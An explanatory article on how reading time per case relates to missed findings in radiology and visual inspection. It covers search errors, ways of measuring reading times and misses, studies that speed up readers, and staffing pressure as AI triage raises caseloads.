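# Reading speed and missed findings in radiology and visual inspection, and how to set time per case when AI triage raises caseloads

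## What a time budget per case is and how findings get missed

Radiologists search medical images for signs of disease, and industrial inspectors search castings, welds or circuit boards for defects. Both are usually rare and often small, and reviewers in both fields miss some that anyone can see once they are pointed out. Reading time is the time a reviewer spends on one case, from opening it to signing the decision. The time budget is the time that an employer, payer or rule allows or assumes for the case.

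A Florida lawsuit that became widely known in 2020 centred on how long a radiologist spent reading one case. According to the American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin (2020), a 64-year-old man on blood thinners hit his head on a filing cabinet, and the hospital took CT scans (stacks of X-ray cross-sections) of his head and neck. The radiologist reported a scalp haematoma but not an acute subdural haematoma, a bleed between the brain and the membrane around it. The hospital sent the man home, his condition worsened, and he died a day after doctors elsewhere diagnosed massive bleeding inside his skull. His widow's lawyers sued in April 2017, according to Radiology Business' *$2M settlement after subpoena of radiologist's keystrokes finds lax CT reading*. They then subpoenaed the workstation's keystroke record and used it to calculate a reading time of 6 minutes 27 seconds for 691 images.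 One of them calculated that this was half a second per image and called it "insanity", as quoted in Health Imaging's *Seconds spent interpreting CT scans results in $2M settlement to widow*. The parties settled for $2 million, so no jury decided whether the time was too short.

Radiologists do not give every image equal attention, though the lawyer assumed they should when dividing up the time. The reasons they read unevenly affect what any time budget can achieve.

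### From first glance to decision

The usual account of image reading dates to 1978, when Calvin Nodine and Harold Kundel proposed three phases: an overall impression, a search with focused attention, and a decision. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which expert radiologists picked out abnormal images within about a quarter of a second. But this first impression is crude. In a test described in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019), radiologists who saw chest X-rays for a fifth of a second classified about 70% correctly, compared with nearly all when they had unlimited time. In another experiment, radiologists who saw mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds could tell normal from abnormal better than chance, but did no better than chance at marking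 the suspicious spot.

So the reader has to search, because the eyes stop about four times a second and at each stop can detect a faint target only in a small area around the point of gaze. For low-contrast lung nodules (small round spots that may be cancer), Kundel's group put the radius of that area at 3.5 degrees of visual angle. A thumb's width at arm's length covers about two degrees. The radius differs for other tasks, and readers can detect large or obvious targets farther from the point of gaze. At four stops a second, the Florida radiologist had time for about 1,550 stops in those six and a half minutes, or a little over two per image, if he did nothing else.

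That is far too few to inspect every part of every image, but experts do not try to. As readers gain skill, they look at less of the image because they have learned where disease does not occur. In a study of lung CT that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue, and that portion contained 75% of the nodules. This search was efficient, but it left a quarter of the nodules outside the searched volume.

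People are also poor judges of where they have looked. Wolfe and colleagues showed people a scene for three seconds, then asked them to click on twelve places where they had looked. Their answers were no better than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked. The study used everyday scenes, not scans, but the result gives some reason to distrust a reviewer's feeling of having been thorough.

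After looking directly at a finding, the reader must still distinguish it from the background and then decide whether to report it.

### A single film and a CT stack

A chest X-ray or a mammogram is one flat picture, and the first impression can take in all of it. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) compares a CT scan to a sliced loaf. The radiologist scrolls up and down through the slices and never sees the whole volume at once. Movement then becomes a cue, because a nodule appears and disappears within a few slices, while a blood vessel continues through many.

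Radiologists scroll through scans in different ways. Trafton Drew and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 radiologists searching lung CT for nodules and sorted them into two groups. "Drillers" hold their gaze on one part of the lung and move quickly through the slices, while "scanners" look widely across each slice and move slowly in depth. The drillers did better, but according to the review *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, they also tended to read more CT cases per week, so practice may explain part of their lead. Wu and Wolfe think there is too little data to recommend either method. Readers of breast tomosynthesis, which also produces a stack of slices, seem to mix the two.

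Seconds per image is a bad unit for a time budget. A computer can cut the same scan into slices one or five millimetres thick. The thinner slices produce five times as many images of the same anatomy, but nothing suggests they need five times the reading time.

### Kinds of miss

A miss is a visible finding that the reviewer did not report. Kundel, Nodine and Dennis Carmody used eye tracking to sort the misses of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules. About 30% were search errors, in which the clinician never looked at the nodule. About 25% were recognition errors, in which the clinician looked at it only briefly. The remaining 45% were decision errors, in which the clinician looked at the nodule long enough to take it in but still did not report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) puts the dividing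 line between recognition and decision errors at 600 milliseconds of gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule.

That cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* cautions that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off may put some misses in the wrong group. The wider point that readers often look at what they miss does not depend on the exact cut-off. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection* covers chest X-ray work in which readers who missed a nodule after looking at it had spent an average of 3.1 seconds on it. More time per case should help most against search errors. It is less clear how much another ten seconds would help with a nodule that the reader has already examined and dismissed.

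Hospitals have no eye trackers in their reading rooms, so they classify errors more coarsely. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, attributes 60–80% of radiologists' errors to perception, meaning that the radiologist did not identify an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. The other 20–40% are misinterpretations, in which the radiologist saw the abnormality but misjudged what it meant. These categories do not match Kundel's exactly. A decision error in Kundel's sense is a failure of judgement, but the report does not mention the abnormality, so an auditor who has only the report will probably count it as a failure of perception.

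The Florida case resembles satisfaction of search, in which a reader who has found one abnormality misses another. Brady cites a review of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre in which this accounted for 22%, second to under-reading at 42%. Doctors had chosen these errors for discussion at case conferences, so the shares may not hold for everyday work. Later research has mostly contradicted the explanation implied by the name, that readers are content with the first find and stop looking. In one eye-tracking study, readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed.

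What readers expect to see also affects what they miss. Drew's team put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last lung CT of their experiment. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, although 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Radiologists would not expect a gorilla in a lung, so the test exaggerates the effect, but it shows that readers looking for something else can miss a visible object even when they look straight at it.

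### Counting misses and false alarms

A reader can miss an abnormality or report one that isn't there. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone reads 1,000 cases, 100 of which are abnormal.

| | Reader calls it abnormal | Reader calls it normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal cases | 80 (correct) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Normal cases | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (correct) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

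Prevalence is the share of cases in the queue that are abnormal, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the reader calls abnormal, here 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the reader calls abnormal, here 5%.

The decision threshold is how much evidence the reader needs before calling a case abnormal. A reader who starts to require more evidence might find 70 of the 100 and raise only 18 false alarms. This reader misses more and raises fewer false alarms, but is no worse at telling abnormal cases from normal ones, so a count of misses means little without the count of false alarms.

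A change in prevalence can also mislead. If prevalence drops to 1% and the reader performs exactly as before, ten of 1,000 cases are abnormal, and the reader finds eight and misses two. A manager who tracks misses per thousand cases would see a tenfold improvement, even though the reader is no better at finding abnormalities. False alarms rise to about 50, so only about one in seven of the reader's alarms is genuine, compared with nearly two in three before.

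Prevalence is low in screening mammography, and many European programmes guard against misses by double reading. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third reader or a joint discussion settles disagreements. If two readers like the one in the table missed findings independently of each other, both would miss only four of the 100 abnormal cases, compared with 20 for a single reader. The real gain is smaller because both readers tend to miss faint cancers. Double reading also increases false alarms. At least one of the two readers would flag about 88 of the 900 normal cases, so disagreements need arbitration. Double reading takes at least twice the reader time per case, and it is not routine in the United States, where payers do not reimburse the second reading.

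### Three kinds of time budget

"Time budget" can mean a minimum time per case, an average time per case used for staffing, or a cap on cases per shift. People who argue about reading speed often mean different things by it.

A minimum time applies to every reading and can expose work that nobody did. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that a US radiology company paid $3.1 million to settle claims that it rubber-stamped the work of unlicensed readers in India, and that one of its radiologists had frequently signed CT reports in under 30 seconds. A minimum is much harder to justify as a guarantee of quality, because an obvious fracture and a subtle tumour need very different reading times.

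A manager can use the average time per case to estimate how many readers to employ. The average covers both quick and slow cases, but it doesn't show how long any one case will take. The staffing estimate also depends heavily on how many hours are available for reading. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, British consultants spend 48% of their time reporting, and most of the rest goes on meetings, advice to other doctors, and teaching. On a full-time contract of about 42 hours, that leaves some 20 hours a week. At an average of ten minutes per case, a consultant can read about 120 cases a week, whereas a planner who counted all 42 hours would expect 250.

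A cap limits the shift volume, the number of cases one reviewer reads in a shift. It guards against overload across the day, but a reviewer can stay under the cap and still rush every case to go home early. All cases also count equally toward the cap unless the department weights them. Hospitals often weight cases with relative value units, points that reflect the time, complexity and resources of each type of examination.

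If a department raises the minimum time per case and the number of cases stays the same, shifts get longer or some cases wait. Capping caseloads without adding staff directly makes some cases wait.

### Why the budgets are under strain

McDonald, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging*, counted every CT and MRI examination at one American institution from 1999 to 2010. Examinations grew by about 75% and images roughly tenfold. The number of images each radiologist had to interpret per minute rose from 2.9 to 16.1, leaving three to four seconds per image. This average covers a full eight-hour day, including interruptions, so it is not comparable with the half-second in the Florida case.

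Workloads have also risen on nights and weekends. In *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, Bruls and Kwee (2020) found that on-call work at a large Dutch general hospital, measured in relative value units each January, rose fourfold between 2006 and 2020. CT accounted for more than four fifths of the increase, and the hospital had not added radiologists to the on-call shift. In *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours*, Lamberts, Kasalak and colleagues (2025) used the same units to measure on-call work from urgent head and neck scans at a Dutch university hospital. It rose by 130% between 2009 and 2023, while staffing per shift stayed the same. The number of CT scans grew by 80%, and the scans also became more complex. Each study covers only one hospital, but national figures from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists also show work growing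 faster than staffing. In the latest year, complex imaging, mainly CT and MRI, grew by 9%, while the number of consultants who read it grew by 4.3%.

Not every count shows a rise. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes an analysis of 46 million examinations at about 170 American sites, in which the average radiologist read 49.1 examinations a day in 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024. The busiest quarter of radiologists went from 56.6 to 73.9, while the bottom quarter fell from nearly 79 to 54. Since the bottom quarter started out ahead, radiologists were probably grouped by their workload at the end of the period, which alone would widen the gap.

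Workload can also grow while the number of cases stays flat. At a health network in Melbourne, monthly studies per radiologist fell by 13% between 2009 and 2022, while images per radiologist rose by 441% (Troupis, Lau and Troupis, *Increasing Volume and Complexity of Medical Imaging*). The increase in reading time lies somewhere between these two figures, because the image count overstates the extra work, owing to the changes in slice thickness described above, and the study count understates it.

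Three quarters of British radiology departments now use AI in some form. Among those that use it to help interpret images, nearly three quarters told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload. AI triage goes further by sorting cases by suspicion, so that people read the most suspicious cases first, and fewer people, or none, read the least suspicious. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) discusses proposals of this sort for mammography, in which software would take normal screening examinations off the radiologist's list and so change the mix of cases that a time budget has to cover.

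## Measuring reading time and missed findings

A department or plant needs to know how long its reviewers take now and how much they miss before it sets a limit. Hospital computers record times, but mostly for other purposes. Nobody records a miss when it happens, because the reviewer doesn't know about it.

### Timing a reading

The easiest way to estimate reading time is from the times at which radiologists sign their reports. If a radiologist signs a chest X-ray at 9:00 and a CT scan at 9:30, the scan counts as taking 30 minutes. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, used this method to time 5,191 CT examinations of the colon, read by seven radiologists at two British hospitals. The method gives no time for the first case of the day, so they had to exclude 329 cases. Radiologists also sign reports in batches, which makes some readings look impossibly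 short, and take phone calls, which makes others look long. The team therefore dropped every time under 5 minutes or over 60. That is reasonable for research, but an auditor who does the same may discard the hurried readings that the audit should find.

Interruptions can badly distort average reading times. In *Time Is Money*, Sexauer and Bestler (2022) measured the time from the start of dictation to the first save for 108,310 CT examinations at a Swiss university hospital. For head CT, the mean was 27 minutes and the median was 9. A report left open overnight adds hours to the recorded time, while a radiologist who saves early to answer the phone leaves a record that is too short. Two radiologists timed themselves without the interruptions and averaged about 15 minutes per head CT, so the raw mean was far too high and the raw median too low. Sexauer and Bestler assumed that true reading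 times follow a bell curve and discarded records that did not fit, which gave an estimate of 16 minutes, close to the self-timed average. Their measurements still excluded any time a radiologist spent looking at the images before starting to dictate.

Viewer logs start timing when the reader opens the images. They record that a case was open, but not whether anyone was looking at it. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* used these logs for chest X-rays and excluded reading times over 51 seconds as probable interruptions. In *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, 7.5% of the reading times were missing or unreliable.

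An observer can time readers and subtract phone calls, but this is expensive, and readers may slow down if they know someone is timing them. Self-timing is cheaper but can leave gaps. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* reports that four radiologists in a British lung screening trial submitted times for between 71% and 100% of their cases. If they forgot to record times mostly when they were busy, the most important times are missing. A sensible compromise is to use logs for every case and observe a small sample of each case type to check the logs' accuracy. A plant can do the same if its inspectors log a decision on each part.

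The department also has to choose which cases to average. Radiologists must measure and describe each polyp they find, so those who find more will have longer average times even if they search no more carefully. Obaro and colleagues therefore averaged only the cases in which the radiologist reported no polyp, and called this the negative interpretation time. The idea came from colonoscopy, where many services track how long a doctor takes to withdraw the scope when there is nothing to remove. This average is a better measure of scrutiny, though it still includes time spent checking the other organs on the scan. It was 17 minutes at one hospital and 35 at the other, so the team compared each radiologist only with colleagues at the same hospital.

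### Finding the misses

Published error rates vary partly because some researchers divide errors by the number of abnormal cases and others by the number of all cases, including normal ones. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, radiologists err on about 33% of abnormal films but about 4% of all imaging studies in ordinary practice.

**Corrected reports.** When someone notices a miss, the radiologist adds a correction to the report, and a department can count these corrections. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, combined all corrected reports at an American academic hospital with a small random review of past cases. They found 643 errors in seven years, or 2.36 per 1,000 examinations. Brady puts the everyday error rate in radiology at 3–5%, or 30 to 50 per 1,000. If that rate applied at this hospital,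 the study found between about one in 13 and one in 21 of the errors. The comparison is rough because Brady's figure covers all of radiology, not just neuroradiology, but Ivanovic and colleagues also say they detected only a fraction of the errors.

Many corrections to reports have nothing to do with missed findings. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, tracked changes to 78,625 trainees' draft reports, and "right" and "left" were among the words that changed most often. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, reviewers corrected between 4% and 61% of reports, depending on the junior radiologist and the shift. This wide range probably reflects the reviewers' habits as well as the juniors' mistakes.

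**Random peer review.** Many American departments use RADPEER, a scoring system run by the American College of Radiology. When radiologists compare a new scan with older images, they also score the earlier report. The original scale had four points, from 1 for agreement to 4 for missing a diagnosis that a radiologist should almost always make. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* describes the 2016 version, in which 1 means agreement, 2 an understandable miss and 3 a miss that should not have happened. The College announced that RADPEER QI would replace RADPEER in summer 2026, adding case conferences and other shared learning to the scores.

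Radiologists do not always complete the peer reviews assigned to them, and they tend to score leniently. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013), software picked 2,241 earlier cases for ten Canadian radiologists to score. They scored 76% of them, and one radiologist scored only 26%. They found clinically significant discrepancies in 0.6% of the reviewed cases, within the published range of 0.2% to 3.0%. The paper also cites evidence that some reviewers gave a score of 1 while criticising the report in their comments. Scores are not very consistent between reviewers either. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, by Leila Bender's group, 21 raters scored known discrepancies and agreed with a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

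Randomly selecting three cases for review in a shift of 30 can catch at most about a tenth of the misses, but the department can scale up the result to estimate the total, which it can't do with corrected reports. That estimate is affected by reviewers' mistakes. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (Äijö, Elgort and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 radiologists, each with a true error rate of 17% and 90 reviewed cases. With one reviewer per case, the estimated rate was typically about nine percentage points too high, because some of the "errors" were the reviewer's. Even with a reviewer who was never wrong, the estimate for an individual radiologist could be off by seven or eight points, because 90 cases are too few.

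**Double reading.** A second reading of every case catches more findings, but how many more depends on who the second reader is and whether they have seen the first report. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22% across 46 studies. Many discrepancies matter little. In one included study of 512 abdominal trauma scans, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, but this changed the care of only 2.3% of patients.

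Screening gives a better idea of what two readers overlook together. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023) describes an Oslo trial in which each woman had an ordinary mammogram and tomosynthesis, and two radiologists read each type independently. The two mammogram readers found 175 cancers between them, but only one of the two caught 52 of these. A later review judged that 44 of those 52 had been visible enough to act on. It also found 27 such cancers that both mammogram readers had missed and the tomosynthesis readers had caught, and six more that came to light only after screening. Double reading of the mammograms therefore caught 44 (57%) of the 77 visible cancers that at least one reader missed. The true share is probably lower, since some cancers that everyone missed may not have surfaced yet.

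AI software can now serve as a second reader in an audit while taking little of a radiologist's time. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, AI disagreed with 5,289 of 25,104 reports. A radiologist reviewed the disagreements in under five hours and confirmed 47 clinically relevant misses. This human check is essential. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI output differed from the report in 546 of 650 examinations, and the adjudicating radiologist upheld all but two of the reports. AI also misses findings, including 37 fractures that radiologists found in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*. A department that uses one program for both triage and audit should expect it to overlook some cases at both stages.

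**Cancers between screening rounds.** An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screening examination and before the next appointment, and not all interval cancers are misses. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewed 46 from Norway. Eight had been obvious on the earlier images, ten had shown subtle signs, and 19 had shown nothing to justify calling the woman back. Reviewers find a cancer more easily when they know where it later appeared. In one study that Brady cites, reviewers saw signs of cancer on 41% of earlier mammograms when they did not know the outcome and on 75% when they did.

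Most misses take longer to surface. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes an earlier Norwegian trial in which reviewers judged that one of 19 interval cancers and 17 of 91 cancers found at the next screening round had been missed. A programme that counted only interval cancers would have found one of those 18 misses. The next round comes two years later, a long wait for anyone testing a new time budget.

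**Test cases in the queue.** A department can also measure missed findings by adding cases with known answers to the normal queue. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 American radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. A separate test session can therefore greatly understate how much readers miss at work.

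This method identifies every miss among the inserted cases but can't detect misses among the real ones. It is also fiddly, because staff must invent names and records and keep the fake reports out of the official system. The 30% is not a general miss rate, because radiologists had already missed some of the cancers once. Seeding is simpler in a plant, which can add parts with confirmed defects to its line and has no patient records to fake.

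### Why slow reading can look dangerous

Comparing reading times for missed and correctly read cases can wrongly suggest that readers should speed up, because the cases with errors may have taken longer. In the Oslo trial, the median reading time for an ordinary mammogram was 32 seconds if it was normal and 48 seconds if the reader missed a cancer. In neuroradiology, reports with errors took 16.3 minutes on average, compared with 14.8 for the others, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*.

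The more likely explanation is that hard cases take longer and readers miss more in them. A faint cancer may make a reader hesitate before calling the case normal. When the Oslo readers did find a cancer, they took a median of 88 to 106 seconds, partly because they had to examine and score it.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Ivanovic and colleagues did not adjust for case complexity, and they note that busy shifts may contain more simple scans. If so, comparing busy and quiet shifts would make high volume look safer than it is.

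Comparing each reader's results only with their own removes differences between readers in skill and habit, which are large. One Oslo radiologist took a median of 14 seconds to read a normal mammogram, while another took 37. But a reader's fast days may be the days with easy cases, and fast cases also tend to come late in a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* covers four laboratory studies in which time per case fell by 9% to 23% as the session went on, so an analyst who ignores when in the session each case was read will confuse the effects of speed with those of tiredness.

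Matching by case type solves part of the problem. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* modelled reading time on the number of images, breast density, the radiologist's assessment and the number of marks placed by detection software. Each mark added about 4% to reading time. For an audit of misses, it is safer to match on factors fixed before reading starts, such as the type of scan, the number of images and whether the case is urgent. The radiologist's assessment is a poor choice because it would match missed cancers with normal cases.

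Random assignment also balances differences that nobody recorded. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a trial of case order in English breast screening, with data from more than a million women. In half the reader pairs, both people read each batch in the same order, and in the other half, one read it in reverse. A department could test a time budget similarly by drawing lots each day to decide which readers work under the lower cap.

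### How many cases a comparison needs

Misses that an audit records are so rare that even a fair comparison needs a great many cases. Ivanovic and colleagues recorded about 1.6 errors per 1,000 examinations on lighter shifts and 2.6 on heavier ones. Suppose a department wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The number of cases needed in each group is

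n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With 0.0016 and 0.0026, this gives about 33,000 cases in each group, or 66,000 in all. The same formula shows how much a better way of finding misses would help.

| Measure | Lower rate | Higher rate | Cases in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded errors per 1,000 cases | 1.6 | 2.6 | 33,000 |
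| The same, if the audit found ten times as many errors | 16 | 26 | 3,200 |
| Share of inserted test cancers missed | 20% | 25% | 1,100 |
| Share of inserted test cancers missed | 12% | 30% | 80 |

The 16 neuroradiologists in the study read a little over 250,000 examinations in seven years, or about 2,200 a year each if all of them worked throughout. At that pace, one reader would need about 30 years to fill both groups. In one year, a reader with the higher error rate would average about six recorded errors, and a reader with the lower rate would average between three and four. The reader with the higher rate would still have nearly a one in five chance of recording three or fewer, so one reader's record cannot show whether a limit is safe.

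All 16 together could reach 66,000 cases in about two years if the work were split evenly between the groups. They would need somewhat more cases if errors cluster by reader, though Ivanovic and colleagues estimated that this clustering increased the variance by only about 10%. A smaller department would have to pool its records with others or find a larger share of its misses.

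## Faster reading and the minimum time per case

Experimenters can separate the effect of speed from that of difficulty by fixing the reading time and using images with known answers. They have done this with chest X-rays shown for a fraction of a second and CT scans read in half the usual time.

### Seconds on a chest film

Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (*Lung lesions*, 1988) showed four observers the chest X-rays of 40 patients with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. The observers viewed the X-rays for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or as long as they liked. In a quarter of a second, about as long as the eyes rest on one point, they detected 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98% and 74%.

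Observers missed 30% of the obvious cancers in a single glance but could find nearly all of those with more time. Even with no time limit, they missed about a quarter of the subtle cancers. Their false alarm rate was 20%, so reluctance to call films abnormal doesn't explain those misses. Most of the benefit of extra time came in the first four seconds. Observers missed more cancers at one second or less than at four seconds or more, and they performed about as well at four seconds as with no limit.

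Four seconds is not a safe reading time for a chest X-ray. The experiment measured how long it takes to detect one kind of disease when the reader is looking for it, and two thirds of the films showed cancer. A radiologist at work also checks the heart, the bones and any tubes, compares older films and dictates a report, and the time allowed per case has to cover all of this.

Training also affects how much a reader gets from a glance. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, 16 radiologists classified chest X-rays well above chance after seeing them for a fifth of a second, and did better with half a second. Medical students did no better than chance at either exposure.

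Treviño and colleagues tried something similar with prostate MRI. They showed radiologists stacks of 26 images as a brief film, at as little as 48 milliseconds per image, or about 1.25 seconds for the whole stack. The radiologists could tell normal stacks from abnormal ones better than chance, which is far below the accuracy a patient needs. No one seems to have tested a series of longer exposures with CT or MRI to find where accuracy levels off.

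### Half the usual time on a CT scan

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey tested halving the reading time, a change closer to what a manager might ask for. According to *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015), they first found that five experienced radiologists normally took an average of 10 minutes 9 seconds to read a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and a different 12, of similar difficulty, in half the time, using their everyday workstations and dictation software. Another experienced radiologist reviewed the reports and graded the mistakes.

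The five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 readings (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed. Five of those 16 were on scans in the simplest of the four grades, which had no complex findings and no earlier scans to compare. Sokolovskaya's team took this as a sign that hurried radiologists can miss obvious as well as subtle disease.

The result is based on 22 misses. The published p-value is 0.032, and one fewer miss at the fast speed would have raised it to about 0.05. A rough 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 3 to 30 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. This interval is too narrow because it treats the 120 readings as independent. They came from only five people, two of whom made more mistakes than the others at both speeds.

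The evidence looks even weaker when counted by reader rather than by reading. Four of the five readers did worse at double speed and one did better. If speed made no difference, at least four of five would still do worse at double speed about 19% of the time. The readers also saw different scans at each speed, and the findings may not have been equally easy to see even though the scans were matched by difficulty grade. The headline result counts misses but not false alarms, so some of the change could reflect readers requiring stronger evidence before reporting a finding.

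The study's finding is more credible because its direction agrees with much other work. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* surveys experiments in which people searched for letters, shapes or items in X-ray images under time pressure. Some experimenters imposed the same limit on everyone, and others based it on each person's normal pace, as Sokolovskaya's team did. Time pressure consistently made people faster and less accurate. It is reasonable to accept that halving the time on an abdominal CT causes misses, but to treat the size of the effect as unknown.

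The study doesn't show how smaller cuts in reading time would affect accuracy. A straight line between its two results would add about three major misses per 100 scans for each minute saved, but accuracy might equally hold steady down to seven minutes and then fall sharply. It is also unclear how the radiologists saved the five minutes. Dictating more briefly harms accuracy less than skipping a pass through the lungs or the bones.

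### Records that point the other way

Hospital records do not show the same pattern. Ivanovic's group compared 564 neuroradiology examinations with errors to 1,019 without, matching each error to up to two examinations of the same type read by the same radiologist. Reports with errors took longer on average, as mentioned earlier, but that difference could easily have been chance. After the group also adjusted for factors such as shift volume and weekend work, longer reading times went with higher odds of error (an odds ratio of 1.18). The adjustment probably mattered because radiologists on busy shifts read faster and also make more errors, which partly hides the link between long readings and errors unless the analysis accounts for shift volume.

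However, the timing was crude. The group timed each case from the end of one report to the end of the next, including interruptions, and the spread of the times was larger than their average. Interruptions could explain the result, because they lengthen the recorded time and may also make the radiologist lose track of the search.

*Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2020) describes a study by Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at St George's in London. He reviewed two years of cases from his department's discrepancy meetings and kept only those in which the report did not mention the abnormality. He compared each with a randomly chosen scan reported by the same person, of the same type and body part, for the same clinical reason and at about the same time of day. The 27 CT scans with misses had taken 25.8 minutes on average, and their controls 25.0. The 30 X-rays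 with misses had taken 1.2 minutes on average, and their controls 1.0. Lazic found no significant difference and concluded that speed seemed to matter less than other causes of error.

The matching was careful, but the audit was too small to support much of a conclusion. CT reading times varied so widely that the result is compatible with missed cases being read anywhere from about eight minutes faster than the controls to nearly ten minutes slower. The audit had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 12 minutes or more, which is half the normal reading time. For X-rays, the uncertainty is about as large as the reading time. Lazic acknowledged that the sample was small and that colleagues may not have referred every miss to the meeting.

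Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin reviewed the wider literature in 2019. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that they criticized many papers for relying on a few radiologists reading a few cases, and said researchers struggle to account for fatigue and distractions. They also argued that faster reading can go with greater accuracy, since radiologists who read the studies they trained for tend to be both faster and more accurate. They concluded that many factors influence accuracy and "the speed of interpretation is not one of them".

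That goes further than Muroff and Berlin's evidence. They have good grounds for saying that nobody can identify careless radiologists by their speed. But a fast specialist who is accurate at eight minutes per case may still miss more findings at four, and a shortage of good studies can't rule that out.

### How speed can cause misses when missed cases take longer

An invented example shows how the experiments and the records can both be right. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 abnormal cases, 800 easy and 200 hard, and reading twice as fast doubles the share missed in each group.

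| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Time per easy case | 8 min | 4 min |
| Easy cases missed | 8 (1%) | 16 (2%) |
| Time per hard case | 20 min | 10 min |
| Hard cases missed | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Total missed | 28 | 56 |
| Average time on missed cases | 16.6 min | 8.3 min |
| Average time on the other cases | 10.2 min | 5.0 min |

Rushing doubles the number of missed cases. But whether or not readers rush, an auditor will find that the missed cases took over 60% longer to read than the others.

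Comparing different readers of the same abnormality is a stronger test than matching cases by type of examination, as Ivanovic's group and Lazic did. Skaane and colleagues made this comparison in the Oslo screening trial, for cancers with star-shaped outlines that only tomosynthesis had revealed. In one of the two tomosynthesis arms, readers who found these cancers took a median of 224 seconds, and those who missed them took 58.5. In the other arm, the medians were 208 and 69.5 seconds. For 13 of 28 such cancers that were visible enough to act on, the reader who missed the cancer spent less than the median time for a normal case.

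There is no sign that the reader hesitated in those 13 cases. More searching might have helped, but the comparison can't prove it, because finding a cancer itself lengthens the reading, and some readers who missed the cancer might still have missed it with another minute.

In the other misses, readers show signs of hesitation. In *Time-dependent observer errors in pulmonary nodule detection*, radiologists, radiographers and novices searched 120 chest X-rays for lung nodules. They looked longer at the nodules they missed than at the harmless spots they correctly dismissed.

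The kind of error may also change with speed. Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, sorted 254 errors at an American academic hospital into errors of perception and misinterpretations. Radiologists read an average of 6.01 cases an hour (about ten minutes per case) on shifts with errors of perception, and 5.03 (about twelve minutes per case) on shifts with misinterpretations. The study had no error-free cases for comparison, so it could not show whether the faster shifts had more errors overall. The result fits the idea that hurried readers overlook things, while slower readings include more cases that are hard to judge.

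### Making readers slow down

Even if rushing causes misses, forcing people to slow down may not prevent them. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made people respond more slowly in a laboratory search for rare targets in non-medical images, the error rate did not noticeably change. One explanation is that people who seldom see a target come to demand more evidence before reporting one, and extra time does not lower that threshold.

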